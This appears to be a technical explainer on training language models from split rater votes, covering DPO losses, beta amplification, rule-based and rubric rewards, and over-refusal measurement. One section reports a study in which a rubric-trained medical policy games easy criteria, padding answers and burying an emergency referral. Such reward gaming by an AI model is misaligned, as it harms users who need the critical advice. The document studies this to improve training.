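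IPO's reward for a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response drawn from the model that produced the data. This doesn't assume that raters make errors or that their preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is essentially the Borda count, so a response that few raters rank last can again beat the majority's first choice. IPO's gaps between responses are not log-odds, so a gap of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a particular probability that raters will prefer one to the other.

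Geometric averaging uses the vote share in yet another way. In the DPO loss, it replaces A's probability with π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p) and B's with π(B)^p × π(A)^(1−p), and does the same for the starting model. After taking logarithms, the loss simplifies to:

loss = −ln sigmoid((2p − 1)βh)

Under geometric averaging, the multiplier for the 3–2 pair is 0.2. At a gap of 0, the slope of the loss is −0.10, the same as with a soft label. At a gap of 2, the slope is still −0.08, so training continues to widen the gap, while the soft label's slope is +0.28 and narrows it. Geometric averaging therefore treats the split as a weak preference for A and pushes more gently, but sets no finite target for the gap. An even split has no effect under this method, whereas a soft label of 0.5 holds the gap at 0.

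A weight can also slow training on doubtful pairs under any of these losses. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use a small model to label the pairs and estimate the probability q that the response it picked is better. They multiply the DPO, IPO or robust DPO loss by 2q − 1, so a pair with q = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.2. Like other weights, this one doesn't change the target for a single row.

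### Uncertainty-normalized margins

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine a margin m, which grows with the strength of the raters' preference, with a scale q for each prompt. They want the scale to account for differences in uncertainty between prompts, and they test two losses:

- Scaling only the gap: −ln sigmoid(βh/q − m)
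- Scaling the gap and the margin: −ln sigmoid((βh − m)/q)

Suppose m is 1 and an uncertain prompt has a q of 2. Under the first loss, the gap must exceed 2 before the number inside the sigmoid becomes positive, so uncertainty raises the required gap. Under the second, the threshold stays at 1, but the gradient at that point is half as large. The second is better suited to contested items, although both losses keep falling as the gap for a single row grows.

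Most prompts in the training data have only one pair, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison can't determine a prompt's scale. They therefore pool information across prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups.
2. Measure each pilot's gaps on the prompts it didn't see, and compare them with the margins.
3. Train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. Gaps that fall short of the margin favor a larger scale, and gaps that exceed it favor a smaller one.
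4. Freeze the network and train the final policy.

The scale reflects where the pilots fell short, which could be due to uncertain raters, a hard task or some other error. Response length can also distort the scale, so the researchers added a version of the second loss that divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

A Skywork reward model compared answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on HelpSteer3 with the new method, against those from a DPO-trained version. With length normalization, the method won on 65.3% of 800 prompts when the scale was learned and 56.6% when it was fixed at 1. Without length normalization, learning the scale made little difference (55.8% against 54.8%). Each result comes from one training run, and judging with a single reward model doesn't measure how much raters would disagree about the answers.

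Khorasani and colleagues also audited HelpSteer3 to see whether strong preferences predict agreement. They hid one rater's vote on a pair and kept the case only if there were at least two other raters and they all preferred the same response. The hidden vote agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their preferences averaged 1 to 1.5 on a three-point strength scale, and 100% of the time when they averaged 2.5 to 3, a difference of only 3.65 percentage points.

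This small difference is weak evidence about contested items, because the audit excludes most of them. A 3–2 vote cannot qualify, since hiding one rater leaves either a 2–2 or a 3–1 split. Only about 118 of the 7,165 hidden votes disagreed with the others. Policy training used only one overall label per pair and dropped ties, so the method had no direct information about how raters split.

### Building the dataset

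A standard DPO dataset has three columns, for the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A developer can fit a 3–2 vote into it in several ways:

| Layout | Rows | Best gap with the ordinary DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| One row with the majority label | 1 | Infinite |
| One row with the vote share in an extra column | 1 | 0.41 |
| One row per vote | 5 | 0.41 |
| One row in each direction, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.41 |
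| One row in each direction, unweighted | 2 | 0 |

The extra column requires a soft-label loss but almost no extra computing time, because DPO already calculates the probabilities of both responses. Using one row per vote works with unmodified software but takes about five times as much computation, and the rows need weights if panels differ in size. Removing duplicate rows from this layout would be a serious mistake, because it would reduce the 3–2 vote to one row for A and one for B, an even split.

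If the software supports weights, two weighted rows give the same result as the extra column. Without weights, the two rows cancel at a gap of 0, whichever response won the vote. The policy then keeps the starting model's relative preference between A and B, which isn't necessarily 50–50. Unweighted rows suit real ties, which developers often discard. Khorasani and colleagues' tie filter removed 22% of the HelpSteer2 records and about 6% of the HelpSteer3 records.

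The layout also determines which loss makes sense. One row per vote already captures the raters' disagreement, so conservative DPO would soften the 3–2 pair's target a second time, from 0.41 to 0.32 if ε is 0.1. Robust DPO needs the individual votes or many similar pairs, because it has no finite target for a single majority label. IPO gives the 3–2 pair a gap of 0.1 with one row per vote, but 0.5 with a majority label.

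All rows for a prompt should go into the same part of the data, as they did in Khorasani and colleagues' five groups. If three votes on the medical pair are in the training set and two are in the test set, the test partly measures whether the policy remembers the pair. Storing the rater's identity, the provision and the strength of the preference with every vote lets the developer produce any of these layouts later without collecting new labels.

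## What the trained policy does on borderline requests

Reward-model training and DPO both turn the vote share into a reward gap between the two responses. How often the trained policy gives a full answer rather than referring the user to a doctor depends on that gap, on beta, and on the starting model. At the usual settings, the policy's split between full answers and referrals is far more one-sided than the vote.

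### From a vote share to a rate of behavior

In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, dividing A's probability by B's removes the constant Z:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

A perfectly calibrated reward model has a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the odds become:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove an equivalent formula for both reinforcement learning and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). In the medical example, the odds in the vote are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a beta of 1 leaves the odds at 1.5, and the policy gives the full answer 60% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10 = 57.7, and the policy gives the full answer 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1.

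The table shows how often the policy gives A when the starting odds are even:

| Vote share for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | Over 99.9999% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.7% | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

A soft label therefore does not preserve the split by itself. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training fails to preserve the split even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With no KL penalty, the best policy gives the majority's response every time, even if the preference for it is only 51%.

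Amplification also shrinks the differences between label treatments that agree on the winner. For the near-copies of the medical pair, the best gaps from earlier sections give these rates of full answers, again with even starting odds:

| Training labels | Best gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels with pseudo-votes | 0.29 | 57% | 94.7% |
| Soft labels | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% |
| Majority labels | 0.77 | 68% | 99.95% |
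| Majority labels weighted by agreement | 1.08 | 75% | 99.998% |
| Unanimous panels only | 2.03 | 88% | Over 99.9999% |

At a beta of 0.1, a user who asks once would hardly notice which treatment the developer chose if the treatments agree on the winner. The choice matters much more when they disagree. In the earlier example of a crude reward model with one score for including a referral, soft labels favored a full answer by 0.08, so the policy would give one 69% of the time at this beta. Majority labels favored a full answer by 1.66, so the policy would almost always give one. Discarding contested items favored the referral by 1.39, so the policy would almost never give a full answer.

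### The starting model's habits

The starting odds may not be even, since a model that has already learned to be cautious might refer users to a doctor 99% of the time. With the same 60/40 vote and a beta of 0.1, the odds of a full answer are 57.7 to 99, so the policy gives one 37% of the time. That share is 1.5% with a beta of 1 and 97% with a beta of 0.05. A low beta overrides the starting model's tendencies, but it also amplifies the majority's lead in the vote.

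Xiao and colleagues point out that a standard KL-trained policy matches the reward model's preferences only if beta is 1 and the starting model favors neither response. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the policy toward the wrong target. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't help either. DPO's implicit reward is also poorly calibrated for responses that the starting model rarely gives, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

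When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with each token. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and users' experience depends on the total probability of each kind of response. A model that usually answers in full can still give a particular long answer a much lower probability than a particular short referral, because there are many more ways to write a full answer.

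If every full answer has one reward and every referral has another, the odds formula also holds for these totals. Otherwise, the spread of rewards matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a behavior more common on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for responses that show the behavior than for those that don't. (The paper's own beta multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the beta used here.)

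Suppose all referrals have a reward of 0, half the full answers have a reward of 0.5, and the other half have −0.7. Full answers then average −0.1, slightly worse than referrals. But with a beta of 0.1, the average of e^(r/β) is 74 for full answers and 1 for referrals. If the starting model gave full answers and referrals equally often, the policy would give full answers 99% of the time, nearly all of them from the high-scoring half. A reward model that overrates one style of answer can therefore determine whether the policy answers a borderline request or refers it, even when the response it favors has the lower average score.

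### Ways to preserve the split

The simplest way to keep a 60/40 vote from becoming a 98/2 policy is to use calibrated rewards and set beta to 1. But the same beta applies to clear provisions. If 95% of raters prefer the response that protects someone's privacy, a policy that starts at even odds and is trained with a beta of 1 still gives the other response 5% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, it almost never does. Lowering beta to enforce clear rules also makes the policy more one-sided on contested ones.

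Slocum and colleagues separate two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. It keeps the policy close to the starting model, and it keeps the policy's responses varied. They give the first job a weight of β and the second a weight of α, which leads to:

π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Ordinary training sets α equal to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds in the vote stay at 1.5 to 1, and starting odds of 99 to 1 shrink to 1.6 to 1. The cautious model above would then give a full answer 49% of the time.

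In tests on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method produced more varied responses than DPO at the same quality. Raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model also adds variety, but the text soon becomes incoherent. The method worked best with α between β and 1, so the researchers did not recommend full proportionality in practice. They suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps when raters disagree by mistake, much as majority voting does. The tests covered general chat, math problems and multiple-choice questions, with no separate results for contested requests.

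Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety and ignores the starting model. In theory, this makes the policy's preferences match the reward model's exactly, but a small OPT model trained this way wrote gibberish because the reward model had never learned to score meaningless text. A second version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Any errors in the reward model's predictions would still carry over to the policy.

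An entropy bonus also skews the policy on borderline requests, because it spreads probability over individual texts and so favors the kind of response that can be written in more ways. Suppose there are eight possible full answers and two possible referrals, and the vote is 60/40 for the full answer whenever one is compared with a referral. A policy that matches the vote on every pair of texts gives a full answer with odds of (8 × 0.6) to (2 × 0.4), or 86% of the time rather than 60%.

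### When the policy should match the vote

Matching the vote shares makes sense when a good result includes variety. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and the rest split among three other options. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time misrepresents what people think. Variety also helps with stories and word choice, where most people would accept many alternatives.

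A specification usually doesn't call for a policy that varies its response to the same request to match the split in rater votes. If the policy gives a full medical answer to 60% of users and a referral to 40%, chance determines which response each user gets, although nothing about the users differs. Such a policy also offers little protection. Suppose raters vote 60/40 against providing information with harmful uses, and the policy matches them by providing it 40% of the time. A user who sends the request five times has a 92% chance of getting the information at least once.

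For compliance, one consistent treatment is usually better unless the specification explicitly allows several. Amplification produces consistency, but it is a poor way to choose the treatment unless the minority made mistakes. If the provision is ambiguous or people's values differ, a low beta can turn a 52/48 vote into a nearly absolute rule that nobody decided on. The developer would do better to settle the question in the specification and relabel the items.

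Forcing raters to choose between two responses can also exaggerate their disagreement, because they may find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject each of three responses to 107 locally relevant prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, so recording a single winner would have discarded a response that most raters accepted.

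The 79% figure shows that people often accept more than one response, but it doesn't by itself show that their verdicts reflect distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each verdict had been random and independent with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. It is useful for developers to collect a pass or fail for each response. If most raters pass both the full answer and the referral, the policy can consistently give either one and few people will object.

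### Five ways of handling disagreement, tested on policies

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies on one set of ratings, handling disagreement among raters in five different ways. The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each scored five responses to gender-related prompts. They used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

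An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes following an instruction, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The dataset had 1,761 prompt-response items, with an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters differed on 85.3% of items, but this counts any difference on the scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The researchers used DPO to train seven open models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change from the untrained models, together with the approximate number of labels that each method leaves:

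| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, with random tie-breaks | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one rater's label | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 | About 260 |

Keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as majority voting and about 21 times as many as requiring unanimity. These label counts are inferred from the size of the dataset and the overall rate of disagreement. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each method produced or say that they equalized the numbers, although they did use equal numbers of ratings when comparing demographic groups.

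The difference in the number of training pairs could be even larger. DPO needs two responses, and the researchers describe the preferred response as the one participants rated higher. If both responses must have unanimous ratings that differ from each other, few pairs would remain. The weak result for unanimity may therefore reflect a lack of data as much as the loss of contested items. Gooding and Mansoor's earlier comparison of reward models avoided this problem by using training sets of equal size.

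Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information and that keeping it makes models safer. They emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. But averaging achieved 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating, and an average doesn't record how raters split. The two best methods both let every rater influence the result, which could help simply by reducing random error.

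Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. With five categories and about three raters, the raters often all choose different ratings, and the method then picks one at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater's label. An odd number of raters choosing between two responses avoids such ties.

The gap of 0.084 between keeping every rating and majority voting is larger than the effect of changing the rating scale or the raters' gender, although it may partly reflect the amount of data. When every rating was kept, toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale and by 0.225 with a three-point scale. With a two-point scale that dropped neutral ratings, it fell by 0.198. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035.

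The training algorithm made a bigger difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lowered it by 0.020. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The five-way comparison used only DPO, so the ranking might differ under reinforcement learning.

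One AI judge produced all the toxicity scores. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, averaged over toxicity and emotional awareness. That is a small sample for a study about disagreement, and scores from a single judge can't show whether the policies reflect the range of views among the 1,095 participants.

Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from handling borderline requests correctly. Everyone can agree that less toxicity is better, but raters disagree over whether a full medical answer is better than a referral. Both responses, and a bare refusal, would probably have a toxicity score near 0. A policy could even improve its score by refusing more often. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by about one point or less on average under each treatment, so the training did not badly damage the models. But MMLU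 does not measure whether a model has started to refuse reasonable requests.

### Refusals and consistency

Ali and colleagues did not measure refusals or test whether their models treated paraphrases alike. The results described earlier for RE-PO, robust DPO and MixDPO are win rates, benchmark scores and average rewards, which can't show whether a policy refuses or complies too often. None of these experiments directly compares label treatments on over-refusal, over-compliance or consistency.

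A reward model gives slightly different scores when a user rewords a request, and the odds formula suggests that a lower beta may turn these small errors into large differences in behavior. If a full answer's score minus a referral's ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 across five wordings, a policy with a beta of 1 and even starting odds gives a full answer between 48% and 57% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the range is 27% to 95%.

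Soft labels could make this inconsistency worse, because they keep the gaps on contested items small. If rewording shifts the gap by up to 0.2 in either direction, the policy trained with soft labels gives full answers on near-copies of the medical pair between 89% and 99.8% of the time at a beta of 0.1. With majority labels, the gap starts larger and the rate stays above 99.6%. The reward model trained on majority labels is less calibrated but would produce the more consistent policy, which is an advantage if the majority is right and a drawback otherwise. This prediction needs testing, since it assumes that both reward models make errors of the same size.

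A fair test would apply each label treatment to the same set of votes, create training sets of equal size, and train policies from the same starting model with the same beta. A large panel would first decide which borderline requests the policy should answer. Refusals on those requests would count as over-refusal, and full answers on the others as over-compliance. Requests that split the panel evenly have no correct response to score against, but they can still be used to check whether the policy is consistent.

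Measuring consistency requires both repeated requests and paraphrases. Two policies might each give a full answer 60% of the time across five wordings of the medical request. The first chooses at random every time, while the second always answers three of the wordings in full and never does so for the remaining two. If a tester picks a wording at random for each response, then for either policy, exactly one of two responses will be a full answer 48% of the time. If the tester repeats the same wording, the first policy still varies 48% of the time, while the second never does. The first policy needs a clearer preference between the two kinds of response, and the second needs training examples that teach it to ignore the wording.

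## Judging each provision separately before combining

Every method so far starts with one verdict per response or pair, so a three-to-two vote doesn't show which provision the raters disagreed about. A developer can instead ask about each provision separately:

1. Turn the specification into questions with short answers, such as "Does the response answer the user's question?" and "Does it warn of serious risks?"
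2. Ask every rater each question about each response.
3. Combine the raters' answers to each question, as a majority label or a vote share.
4. Combine the results for all the questions into a reward, or into a ranking that supplies preference pairs.

In the medical example, all five raters might agree that response A answers the question and split only on whether its warning is strong enough. The developer could then use a soft label for the warning alone, and would know which provision to clarify. But with ten provisions and five raters, one pair of responses needs 100 answers instead of five comparisons, so developers mostly give this work to AI judges.

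### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI broke a safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user's morals, and that it complies with at least part of the request.

The policy assigns each request one of three response types: comply, hard refusal (a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help) or soft refusal (for example, an empathetic reply to someone who asks about methods of self-harm). For each type, rules rank the possible combinations of propositions. When the policy calls for a hard refusal, a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer with disallowed content.

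A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature φ. The reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i φ_i

There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type. To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranked them by the rules, and minimized a hinge loss over pairs:

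loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgmental refusal 2.0 and a plain refusal 1.5. The hinge loss starts at 1.5. If the grader's probability of judgmental language is 0.9 for the judgmental refusal and 0.1 for the plain one, a weight of about −1.9 on that feature brings the loss to zero. The hinge loss stops widening the gap once the better response leads by 1, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening it. But the required lead is 1 for every pair, whether the ranking is obvious or debatable.

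Researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions. Accuracy on these labels averaged 94% with the largest grader and 44% with the smallest, so the method depends heavily on a capable grader.

The researchers compared three policies in a blind human evaluation, with 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. F1 combines the other two columns:

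| Training data or reward | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Rule-Based Rewards clearly reduced needless refusals compared with human safety ratings, but with some loss of safety. Their F1 lead over helpfulness training alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Too few of the human ratings showed a refusal of a safe request ranked low, a flaw that had little to do with disagreement, and the first policy trained on them refused every safe request in the test set. The table shows a second attempt, after the researchers added more low-ranked refusals.

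The weights affected the policy too. In a test on a smaller model, fitted weights avoided needless refusals on 93.7% of the relevant prompts and unsafe content on 94.5%. With evenly spaced weights set by hand, the figures were 90.3% and 96.2%, and multiplying those weights by ten gave 87.7% and 98.6%. (The published table appears to swap these two columns, so the order here follows the accompanying text.)

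Mu and colleagues assume that stakeholders have already agreed on the policy, and they use one grader rather than a panel. Before any grading, human labelers and the automatic system each assigned response types to the training prompts. The humans agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the hard refusals and 96% of the soft refusals. On the remaining prompts, the human and automatic labels differed on which set of rules to apply, and accurate answers about apologies and tone can't resolve that.

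### The discursive dilemma

With a panel of raters, the developer also has to choose whether to combine the answers across raters or across provisions first. Suppose a response complies only if it answers the question and warns of serious risks, and three raters judge it:

| | Answers the question | Warns of serious risks | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
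| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The response passes each provision by two votes to one, so combining the raters' votes on each provision first makes it compliant. But two of the three raters think it fails overall. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure solves all such problems.

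In the premise-based procedure, raters vote on each provision, and the verdict follows from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote on the overall verdict. A response that passes the overall vote also passes every provision, because each rater in that majority answered yes on every provision. The conclusion-based procedure is therefore never more lenient than the premise-based one, and in the table it is stricter.

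If each provision has a right answer, the choice depends on which mistakes are likely. For three raters who are each right 70% of the time on each provision, with independent errors, the chance of a correct verdict is:

| The response actually | Vote on each provision | Vote on the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both provisions | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Breaks one | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Breaks both | 95.3% | 97.7% |

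Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, find that voting on the premises is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes, but not usually, more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalize this model and also favor aggregating the premises first.

The case for voting on each provision gets stronger as the specification gets longer. Suppose a response meets all ten provisions of a specification, and five raters are each right 95% of the time on each one. A majority vote on each provision passes the response 98.8% of the time. A single majority vote on overall compliance passes it only 68% of the time, because each rater has ten chances to find a violation that isn't there.

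The argument for the overall vote is strongest when raters disagree about values. There is no right answer to find in that case, so voting by provision could train the policy on a response that most raters consider a violation. Raters who judge the whole response can also consider how provisions interact, such as when a brief answer is acceptable only because the warning is clear.

A compromise is to keep the size of each majority. Rabinowicz and Bovens consider a version of premise voting that does this in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*. One simple method is to multiply the vote shares. In the example, 2/3 × 2/3 is 0.44, so the response falls just short of 0.5, whereas two majority labels would give it a clear pass. If the developer stores every rater's answers, they can compute both verdicts and review the items where they differ.

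### A weighted sum, a gate or a minimum

Step 4 also affects which response wins. Suppose five raters check two medical answers against four provisions. The table gives the share of raters who pass each one:

| Provision | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Clear | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Doesn't lecture the user | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Warns of a dangerous interaction | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
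| **Weighted sum** | | **0.70** | **0.68** |
| **Gate on the warning** | | **0** | **0.68** |
| **Minimum** | | **0.2** | **0.6** |

The weighted sum is the average of the shares, with more weight on important provisions. It slightly favors Answer 1, since good scores elsewhere compensate for the missing warning. A gate sets the reward to 0 if a serious provision fails, which here means that fewer than half the raters pass it. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. The minimum uses only the lowest share, so raising any other share doesn't change the reward.

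Gates and minimums suit violations that nothing should offset, but they magnify rater error. If ten gated provisions each have a 3% false-alarm rate, 26% of compliant responses will trigger at least one gate by mistake.

Contested provisions make especially bad gates. If support for the warning in Answer 1 rises from two raters to three, the weighted sum rises from 0.78 to 0.85, but the gated reward jumps from 0 to 0.85. At a beta of 0.1, the extra vote doubles the answer's odds under the weighted sum and multiplies them by about 4,900 under the gate.

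*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a sum. Its reward for tool-using AI agents covers four dimensions: choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Breaking a strict criterion triggers a penalty for its dimension, but the total is still a weighted sum. With equal weights, three perfect scores of 1 and a penalty of −1 would average 0.5, so an agent could still earn a fairly good reward after a serious violation.

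In tests, the method nevertheless cut an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. Accuracy in using tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The simpler reward mainly checked whether the agent refused or used a tool, so the comparison supports using more detailed criteria but doesn't test the gate.

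### Rubrics that reward the cheapest criteria

RUBAS scores responses against rubrics, an approach that has been widespread since 2025. A rubric is a checklist of criteria, which a language model often writes separately for each prompt. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1, then adds the weighted results to those from a general checklist on safety, accuracy and formatting.

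They argue that judges can't apply vague criteria consistently. To decide whether an explanation of why water expands when it freezes is "scientifically accurate", a judge must work out what an accurate explanation contains, whereas a criterion that the response mention hydrogen bonding already includes that information. Since broad questions lead to vague criteria, they also rewrote the training prompts as narrower scenarios. This training raised the model's score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original prompts resulted in a score of 68.6. Developers can narrow training prompts this way, but users will still ask the vague versions.

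Adding up scores can cause problems even when the criteria are precise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a weighted sum learns to satisfy whichever criteria are easiest. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training, called coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find, is called appropriateness and fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

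In one test, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. These results showed, before any training, that a policy could raise its reward by dropping the most important advice and naming a relevant item.

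They then changed the reward in several ways:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
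| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the criteria helped a lot, while changing their weights or shortening the answers helped little. In a group whose criteria must all be met, a criterion earns credit only if the others are met too. If the policy meets the other two criteria in a group of three with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, meeting the third earns only 18% of the group's weight on average. Failure clauses cancel a whole group's credit under certain conditions, such as when an answer delays urgent care.

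Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as strict groups, so a hard gate doesn't seem essential. The improvement came from no longer having the judge score each criterion alone. All the trained policies in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because adding material continued to raise the reward across groups.

An AI judge produced these scores, but two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. For a behavior specification, the criteria that are easy to satisfy are probably polite wording, disclaimers and lists of resources. A policy could score points on these while mishandling the decision raters disagree on.

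### A labeler that records each derivation

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) replace weights with explicit rules. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigns six attributes to each request, such as its topic and whether it asks for steps, and four to each response, such as whether it refuses. Eight rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. In each pair, the response with the better verdict is preferred. The system stores the attributes, rules and verdicts, so anyone can recompute the label without running the language model again.

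Here is how the rules would treat the medical example, if the model classifies the referral as a refusal:

| Attributes of the request | Full answer | Referral | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | Full answer |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | Referral |
| Sensitive topic, asks for neither, framed as study | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | Full answer |
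| Sensitive topic, asks for neither, no special framing | No rule applies | No rule applies | No label |

"Sensitive" here means a topic such as chemistry or biology, and self-harm has an additional rule. One attribute can reverse the preference, but a reviewer can see which one did.

The researchers used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to confirm that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts. They also found that 476 of the 5,120 possible attribute combinations match no rule. These checks show that the rules are consistent, but they don't show whether the attributes or the policy are right.

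To test the attributes, six people labeled 200 requests, and the most common answer served as the reference. Eight of the model's outputs were unusable because it wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of attributes. All eight were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. On the usable outputs, agreement with the reference was:

| Attribute of the request | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
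|---|---|---|
| Asks for steps | 76% | 0.46 |
| Framed as learning or research | 78% | 0.48 |
| Topic | 79% | 0.72 |
| Asks for a specific method | 94% | 0.87 |
| Framed as history | 97% | 0.71 |
| Framed as fiction | 100% | 1.00 |

The model wrongly reported a request for steps 43 times and never missed one. On a sensitive topic, this error can make a refusal rank above an answer. The six people did not check the response attributes or the final preferences, so we don't know how many labels were wrong.

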